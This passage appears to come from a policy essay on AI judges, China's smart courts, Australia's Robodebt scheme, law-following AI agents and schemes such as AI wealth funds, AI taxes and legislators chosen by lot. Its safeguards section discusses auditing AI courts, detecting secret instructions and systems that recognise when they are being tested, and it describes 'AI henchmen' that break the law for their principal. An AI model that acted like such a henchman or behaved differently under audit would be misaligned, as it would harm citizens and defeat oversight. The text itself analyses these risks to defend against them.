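Lack of legitimacy may not be the decisive step in the argument, since many human judges are also unelected and a legislature could authorise an AI court by law. But the rest of the argument could still hold. Legislatures leave judges discretion partly because they can't foresee every case. With AI's help they could write rules for thousands of situations, and models' formalism suggests that an AI court would apply those rules as written. Legislatures would then need judges' discretion less, even if people considered the court legitimate.

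This isn't necessarily bad as long as the legislature answers to voters, since they would have more say over the law and judges would have less. Even then, unpopular minorities would be at risk, and so would everyone else if a small group gained control of the legislature.

Michaels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Legal Change, and Separation of Powers*, worries instead that fewer people would pay attention to the law. Lawyers, clerks and law professors follow what judges do because it affects their work. Michaels thinks their shared knowledge may be an important source of the courts' power over the other two branches of government. A president who defies a ruling does so in front of people who understand what he has done. If AI replaced the judges, this community would shrink, and people would have little reason to construct good legal arguments that could not change the result. He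 also doubts that AI could balance respect for precedent against the need to adapt the law to new circumstances.

Winter replies that if AI decided cases, people might turn their attention to the rules, which would be more useful. Public debate often concentrates on extraordinary cases that have little bearing on how the law works overall, and intuitions about such cases are prone to bias. His example is the New York bail program, which lets legislators see a trade-off between jailing and crime that judges who set bail by intuition never present to anyone.

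His reply works well for bail, where a legislature can compare two numbers. It works less well for abuses of power, which often come to light because a lawyer takes up one person's case. But Michaels's argument also needs adjusting, because AI judges respond to better arguments. Advocates would still have a reason to produce them, but AI might do the writing. The community of human lawyers could therefore shrink even if every judge remained human.

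### China's smart courts

China has the world's most comprehensive system of "smart courts", according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). The software reviews case files, finds relevant laws and precedents, drafts decisions in simple cases and detects procedural errors in judges' decisions. The internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou operate entirely online. The AI assists judges, but rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2022 forbid it to decide cases in their place.

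An AI system can strengthen central control over a court without deciding cases. Chinese judges have long worked under the supervision of senior judges and the Communist Party. A court president with 200 judges can read only a small sample of their rulings, but software can check them all. Some Chinese courts have tried programs that compare a judge's draft with rulings in similar cases and flag the draft if it differs too much. A busy judge who expects to have to explain the difference may find it easier to change the draft.

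The same alert might also expose a judge who had taken a bribe. Local officials in China have often pressed judges to favour local companies, and central monitoring could make that harder. This would weaken the county government's control over the judge and strengthen Beijing's. It is unclear how much these programs change rulings. China's courts were not independent before they had AI, so they are poor evidence that AI destroys judicial independence where it exists.

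Scholars elsewhere have proposed similar tools. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests training a model on past cases to determine whether a judge's new decision is consistent with them. This would make it harder for judges to choose the result they want and justify it afterwards. If the parties received the model's answer, they could use it in an appeal, but if it went to whoever decides on promotions, judges would have good reason to avoid unusual rulings, including brave ones.

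### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented examples of a government automating decisions about public income, and of what it took to stop it, though it was neither a court nor AI in the modern sense. The Federal Court found that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019 (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

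The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the government asked for evidence that the reported figure was correct. It demanded repayment from people who could not supply that evidence.

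Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The software would average those earnings over the year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat all 13 reports of no income as false.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The proposal went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015, and the committee approved it. A Royal Commission later found that the proposal had mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles.

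Human reviewers noticed the problem early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the averaging was unlawful, and he did so again four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. In another 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the relevant law.

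The department never appealed against Carney's decisions or others like them. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, but an appeal would have gone to the second tier and made the cases public. Each decision therefore helped only the person who had brought the case, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. Carney's appointment ended that September, after almost 40 years, and was not renewed. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

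Very few people reached the tribunal. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that it dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts. Even the Royal Commission's count of 545 cases is about one for every 800 people affected.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled that investigation.

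The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where the government would have had to defend averaging in public. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The government then consented to court orders in Amato's case, accepting that averaged tax data alone could not establish her debt. BTW Media points out that this was not a judgment after a contested trial. Soon afterwards the government stopped basing debts on averages alone. The New Daily (2026) reports that the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion by June 2026, when a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. Some of the people the government pursued had gone without food, and some had taken their own lives.

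Human review ended Robodebt, but only after four years and in a court that the department could not quietly ignore. An AI tribunal that applied the statute strictly might well have rejected averaging in all 545 cases, including the 114 that people let through. But if the department had written the tribunal's standing instructions, it could have made the tribunal accept averaging in every case by adding one line that averaged income was good evidence.

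### What AI could do for people without power

Robodebt also shows what cheap legal help could achieve. The average debt was about A$4,100, and ten hours of a lawyer's time at A$400 an hour would have cost nearly as much. An AI adviser could have read the letter, spotted the income averaging, found the relevant law and drafted an appeal for a few dollars. If only a tenth of the people affected had appealed, the tribunal would have received about 43,000 cases, and the department could hardly have treated them as isolated mistakes.

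A tribunal of human members could not have heard that many cases quickly. Governments would also have AI lawyers and could use them to contest every claim. But government departments already have lawyers and most welfare recipients have none, so cheap legal help would probably benefit recipients more.

AI could also make it easier to treat the weak and the powerful alike. A court could remove the parties' names before a model read the case, or run the case twice with the minister and the welfare recipient swapped. A different result would suggest favouritism. Winter thinks direct discrimination would generally be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a judge, and that it would be too obvious to occur often if the procedure were transparent. However, a famous case may be recognisable without names, and the swap test is only useful to people without power if somebody outside the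 court can run it.

AI might restrain officials before anyone goes to court. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse illegal orders. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principal loyally and break the law whenever that seems worth the risk.

In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue the system because it is not a person, and the state might be immune. Fear of punishment, which restrains many human officials, would not restrain the system.

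*Law-Following AI* recommends testing agents before they take on sensitive government work. Congress could also declare any official action by an untested agent void. If Australia's welfare department had told a law-following agent in 2015 to send out debt notices based on averaged income, the agent might have checked the social security law and refused. But the department would have had its own view of what that law allowed.

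### Who settles what the law means

*The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (Surden, 2024) traces legal formalists' hope for law that a machine could apply without human judgement back to at least Jeremy Bentham. But where the law is unclear, somebody still has to choose the interpretation that the machine applies, and automation can move that choice from a judge to a programmer or a minister.

An agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which would leave the final word with an existing institution. But some rules that bind a government hardly ever come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore, in its prediction, some ways of influencing the court's decision, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

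In the United States, the president also has a claim to interpret the law, and his interpretations bind the executive branch. If AI agents had to accept them, a president could make almost any order acceptable by having his lawyers declare it legal. If agents could reject them, Congress would have authorised machines to overrule the president's view of the law, which may be unconstitutional. *Law-Following AI* leaves the question open.

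Giving courts the final word concentrates power in a different way, because one trial judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest sending such disputes to three judges chosen at random from different places. They also recognise that agents that rigorously follow the law could become a tool of repression in an autocracy, where the law itself may be unjust.

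Prediction would offer much less protection if the courts ran on AI. Suppose the army's agents and the supreme court used the same model. An agent checking whether an order was lawful would in effect be consulting a copy of the court. The two would nearly always agree, even when both were wrong, and whoever trained the model would have decided the answer for both. Courts and the agents they are supposed to check should therefore not share a supplier.

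New kinds of cases would make the power to interpret the law more important. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems do so at great speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. Until legislatures updated the rules, courts would have to decide what the existing ones covered.

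### Safeguards

Keeping human judges for constitutional cases would put people in charge of the decisions a ruler would gain most from controlling. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* accepts that representation or humanity might be reasons to keep human judges even if a model could do the judging. But constitutional cases can be hard to recognise. Robodebt, for example, looked like a series of small disputes about arithmetic. If software sorted the cases, it could keep the important ones away from the human judges, so anyone who raised a constitutional objection would need a right to have a person read it.

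Human judges also need practice, which they currently get from ordinary cases. A court could give them a random sample of cases to decide without seeing the AI's answers. Comparing their decisions with the AI's would help to detect tampering. Suppose judges decide 1,000 of a court's 100,000 cases each year and normally disagree with the AI in 20 per cent of them. Chance would usually move the disagreement rate by one or two percentage points, so a secret instruction to the AI that raised the rate to 25 per cent would stand out.

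Using several models would restore some of the protection of separate judges. Nine models that yielded independently would be as safe as the nine judges in the example. But the government might be able to pressure all the suppliers at once, for example by threatening their licences. If such pressure has a 5 per cent chance of working, nine models yield about 5.1 per cent of the time, and adding more models hardly lowers that figure. Suppliers from different countries would be harder to threaten together, though few governments would want foreign companies involved in their constitutional cases.

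Publishing a system's instructions is easy and would expose the crudest interference. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and explain in plain language how the process works. It also recommended publishing important first-tier tribunal decisions on social security, which would have exposed Robodebt much sooner. A court could go further by keeping every old version of its model, so that a losing party could rerun the case. It could also announce each update some months before using it, although this would also delay corrections.

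Published instructions don't reveal what a model learned in training. *The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) argues that people must be able to challenge both the data and the algorithm that interprets it. Robodebt shows why they need both, since the tax office's figure for a person's annual income could be correct, and the mistake was in dividing it by 26.

Outside auditors could look for biases that the instructions don't show, but officials can mislead them, as they misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman. Auditors of an AI court would need access to the system itself, so that they don't have to rely on anyone's description of it. They should test it with cases that it can't distinguish from real ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed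 emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested.

Court staff could be another check. Seipel (2020) argues that AI concentrates unchecked power in the leaders of government agencies, and proposes requiring agencies to bargain with their employees' unions before using AI. Clerks who know how a court works might well spot a dangerous change that an outsider would miss. Their union would have much more bargaining power before the court adopted the system than afterwards, when the court would no longer need most of the union's members.

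Enforcement is the hardest point to protect, because a department can lose 431 cases and carry on as before. But in an automated government, a court's orders could go directly to the systems that make payments, without an official's approval. A ruling against averaging might have stopped it for everyone in 2017. A ruler could still order engineers to cut the connection, but they might refuse, and cutting it would make it obvious that he meant to disobey the court.

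## Proposals for keeping power shared without labour leverage

Courts can enforce only the rights that the law gives people, so anyone who expects to lose labour leverage has reason to secure better rights before that happens. Most proposals would give people a share of the income from AI, but fewer would give them something to withhold from a government that ignored them. The table leaves out the vote, which people might keep under any of these proposals.

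| Proposal | What people would receive | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A state fund that owns AI companies | Payments or public services | Nothing |
| Shares in people's own names | Profits | Some tax, and their votes as shareholders |
| Taxes on AI that pay for a basic income | Payments | Nothing |
| Competition policy | Lower prices | Their custom |
| Legislators chosen by lot | Seats in parliament | Consent to new laws |
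| AI that makes workers more useful | Wages | Work |
| People in posts that machines could fill | Wages, for a few | Obedience |

Iranians have received income of this kind without gaining more say over their government. In 2009 the government crushed mass protests over a disputed presidential election. In December 2010 it began paying nearly every citizen roughly $45 a month while it cut subsidies on fuel and bread. At first the payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income. Few countries have come closer to a national *basic income*, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. But the government left the payment unchanged for years while inflation destroyed most of its value.

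### Funds that own AI companies

Alaska has a much older scheme. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put part of the state's oil and mineral revenue into a Permanent Fund, which invests around the world. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026). Nearly 600,000 people qualified that autumn for a $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy payment, as *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports. The payments total about $0.7 billion, less than 1 per cent of the fund's value.

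Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund, but a simple majority of legislators can spend its accumulated earnings (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report*). A formula from the 1980s set the dividend until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it after oil prices fell. The following year, Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that legislators must approve any spending of the fund's income through the ordinary budget process, subject to the governor's veto (Justia, *Wielechowski v. Alaska*, 2017). Legislators have since approved far less than the formula requires.

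They have a reason besides greed, since a bigger dividend leaves less money for schools and roads. Each year the state draws about 5 per cent of the fund's average value, and that draw supplies more than 60 per cent of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Business Wire.

Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed replacing the dividend with a single $10,000 payment, according to KYUK's *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* (2026). At 5 per cent interest, a resident would need $24,000 to replace $1,200 a year, so the offer mainly attracts people who expect further cuts to the dividend. The dividend has probably survived this long because its recipients vote.

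Norway's fund is far larger, at $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 per Norwegian. It pays no individual dividends; instead, parliament spends part of it on public services. The fund now contributes more to the budget than oil does, according to Hill and Menke in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Norwegians rely on their parliament to share this money, as they relied on it to share public money before they found oil.

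Senator Bernie Sanders wants a similar fund for AI. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the Senate in June 2026, would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue new shares to the Treasury until it owned half of each company. His office estimates that a 5 per cent annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

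Congress would have to approve that payout every year, which leaves it as exposed as Alaska's dividend. Sanders cites Alaska as a precedent, but the Alaskan dividends listed in his bill fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The bill also bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would presumably come from company dividends. For the public's half to yield $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable, according to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026).

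Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the same protection against removal for the head of a consumer finance agency, although that agency had one director instead of a commission. If the commissioners' protection failed too, the president might control the half of the industry that the public would own.

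Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has instead suggested a 5 per cent stake, worth about $800 billion. Hill and Menke calculate that selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or roughly $400 a year for each American. They consider this far too little and want a permanent fund.

President Trump has discussed voluntary government stakes with AI companies. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), these would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. It might then hesitate to regulate them or break them up. His administration has already taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies (American Action Forum), but by July 2026 it had published no details of any plan for AI firms (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*,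 2026). Malaysia's prime minister has ordered a study of an AI fund, without settling who would pay for the fund or who would receive the money (Lowyat.NET, *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, 2026).

### Shares in people's own names

Governments could instead give the shares to individuals. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, American officials have discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children. In Britain, Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes a national fund whose dividends would go into savings accounts for every young person.

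Individual ownership could restore some of people's leverage as taxpayers. If citizens own half the capital in the invented economy after automation, they receive 47.5 units in profits and 5 in wages. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, they supply about 13 of the state's 25 units of revenue, compared with 15 before automation and 1.25 if they own nothing. If a state fund collected the same profits and paid them out, citizens would depend on the government for that money instead. The advantage of individual ownership depends on people receiving their profits before tax is deducted, because they can't refuse to pay a tax that the company has already withheld.

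People can also sell what they own. In 1992 Russia gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor Russians sold theirs cheaply, and factory managers and a few investors ended up with much of the industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people would still depend on the government to enforce it.

### Taxes on AI and a basic income

About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. If workers lost their wages, the government would therefore need to tax AI to fund itself, whether or not it meant to share the proceeds.

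Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge customers by the token. The tax would add a percentage to that charge. The customer's country would collect it even if the company kept its computers elsewhere, so companies would find it harder to avoid the tax by shifting profits abroad.

The cloud company running the model would check the token count against its own records. If that didn't work, it would apply a standard rate based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably, so for now every audit would need the intrusive inspection. They suggest that governments track advanced chips to find companies that run free models on their own machines and so have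 no bill to tax.

A bigger gap in the plan is that it would tax only final consumers and exempt AI that one business buys from another, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would pay no token tax on that AI. The tax might raise useful revenue, but it would miss much of the AI use that replaces workers.

American legislators have proposed several taxes, none of which has become law. In August 2026 three House Democrats introduced a tax on AI tokens whose rate would rise with unemployment. The money would fund jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Tying the rate to unemployment makes sense if the aim is to replace lost wages, but workers could lose their leverage while keeping their jobs, and then the rate would not rise.

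Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced the following month, would tax AI use and take 5 per cent of digital advertising revenue and half of excess profits. Part of the money could fund retraining. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that Senator Ron Wyden has proposed up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefit if the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 per cent. Unlike a basic income, these payments would be temporary.

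Conditions on payments would also give officials a way to punish people. If people had to look for work to receive help, an official could deny payments to a protester by deciding that they hadn't tried hard enough. Bell and Korinek advise against work requirements for a different reason, which is that there may be too few jobs.

Wyden has also drafted a tax on data centres' revenue. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin thinks parts of the draft could pass, because Wyden is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027 and some Republicans also want to cut data centres' tax breaks. In the November 2026 elections, voters supported limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures.

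Those votes are a form of leverage that doesn't depend on labour. AI companies need land, water and electricity, and local people can refuse permission to build. But they can't do much about a data centre that is already running, and a company they turn away may build in a poorer town or another country.

### Limits on owners and rulers

Carvalho puts more weight on competition policy. He argues that American law originally aimed to keep companies from becoming politically dominant, and that regulators turned to consumers' interests only later. He wants them to return to the earlier aim. Regulators now often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Four equal companies score 2,500, and if two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750.

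This measure misses control that extends across many industries. In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 per cent of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim on only about 30 per cent of their profits. Carvalho suggests mapping such networks before approving mergers.

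Competition would make it harder for one company to coerce a country, and people who distrusted their AI adviser could switch to another. But companies can compete fiercely without needing ordinary people as workers or customers. Carvalho expects the industry to resist with lobbying and lawsuits, and concedes that citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite. Competition policy may therefore be most useful for keeping the elite divided, as the British elite was when political parties competed to extend the vote.

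Sanders's fund could work against this. His bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, but a fund that owns half of every company gains little when one takes customers from another. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a different control on owners. Every AI company would need a public charter, which the government could revoke, and the government would have a switch to turn off the company's systems, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. These powers would greatly strengthen the state against the owners, but they would also let a president threaten any company that refused to help him.

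To protect citizens from both, Carvalho would choose some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did. Suppose AI companies can count on 60 of 100 elected legislators. If a lottery fills 30 of the seats and the companies keep the same share of the other 70, they can count on 42 and must win over nine ordinary citizens for a majority. In an automated economy, most of those citizens would live on public income and have good reason to defend it.

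Carvalho accepts that choosing legislators by lottery would bring in people who have less expertise and don't have to answer to voters. He thinks expertise will matter less once AI can supply it. But inexperienced legislators might rely heavily on AI advice, which would give influence to whoever built the AI. Companies could also offer them money or jobs after their selection. Short terms and strict rules on gifts would help, if enforced.

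Carvalho also recommends that countries outside the United States have AI systems under domestic ownership and control. He compares them to the nuclear weapons that Britain and France built to avoid depending entirely on the United States. In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about 0.1 per cent of what the Service expected companies to invest in AI in the United States that year. Even a much larger programme would mainly protect the British government from foreign owners and do little to protect citizens from that government.

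### Keeping people necessary

The most direct proposal is to preserve labour leverage. Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Bell and Korinek suggest that governments tie research funding to this aim, give unions a say over new technology, and stop taxing employment more heavily than machines.

Taxing workers and machines equally would make a difference when they cost about the same. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year plus a 10 per cent payroll tax, and an untaxed machine does the job for $52,000. The employer buys the machine, although the worker would be cheaper without the tax. If the machine's price falls to $5,000, however, the government would have to tax it at 1,000 per cent to make it cost as much as the worker. Few governments would do that while foreign competitors could use the machine without the tax.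 Steering AI towards useful work for people may therefore delay the loss of leverage more than prevent it.

Governments could also keep a much smaller number of people in jobs where refusing an unlawful order matters, such as soldiers, police, election officials and the engineers who run government systems. The machines would have to be built so that they couldn't act without these people's consent.

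Suppose 500 officers each control 20 armed drones that will not fly without that officer's approval. If 150 officers refuse an order to attack a crowd, 3,000 of the 10,000 drones stay on the ground. Unlike the recipients of a basic income, the officers could also help enforce the arrangement, because a ruler who wanted to replace them would have to do it while they still controlled the drones.

That security would be dangerous if the officers used it for themselves. In AD 193 Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor and auctioned his throne. Drawing officers by lot from the whole population, for short terms, would make such a closed group less likely to form. A rival's faster, fully automated army would still tempt a government to give up the arrangement. Agreements between the rivals might reduce that temptation, but each side would need a way to check that the other's officers were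 really in control.

### Acting while people still have leverage

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes before they lose every incentive to do so. Carvalho makes the related argument that few people know yet whether they will gain or lose from AI, so even those who may end up rich have reason to support rules that protect the losers. Once the winners know who they are, they will have much less reason to support them.

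West Coast dockworkers made this kind of bargain in 1960. Their union, led by Harry Bridges, let employers bring in machines in return for protection against lay-offs and a fund for wages and early retirement. Containers later cut the number of dockers needed, but those who remained could each stop far more cargo, so the union kept its leverage. A population facing full automation could not expect to keep its leverage this way.

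Waiting has advantages too, because nobody knows how AI will develop. A tax on tokens might be obsolete in ten years if companies stopped charging by the token. High taxes can also drive innovative companies abroad and slow useful work in fields such as medicine. Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could exempt small firms and introduce the tax gradually, once AI profits had become very large. This is hard to reconcile with their call to act early, because a law passed now that takes effect later would give companies years to get it repealed, by which time they would have more money to spend on the effort.

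How long a government can safely wait to act depends on how quickly workers lose their leverage. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that owners became too powerful to tax, a government that waited five years for better evidence would have a 41 per cent chance of being too late. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed making large companies report lay-offs caused by AI, which would provide some of that evidence.

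Alaska shows how hard it is to choose what to entrench. Legislators could cut the dividend because its formula was an ordinary law, but by 2026 Walker's running mate was calling the payments the formula required "financially impossible". Putting that formula in the constitution would have protected residents' dividends but required large tax rises or cuts to services. A constitutional right to a fixed share of each year's draw from the fund would have let the dividend rise and fall with the fund, and legislators could not have reduced the share without voters' approval.
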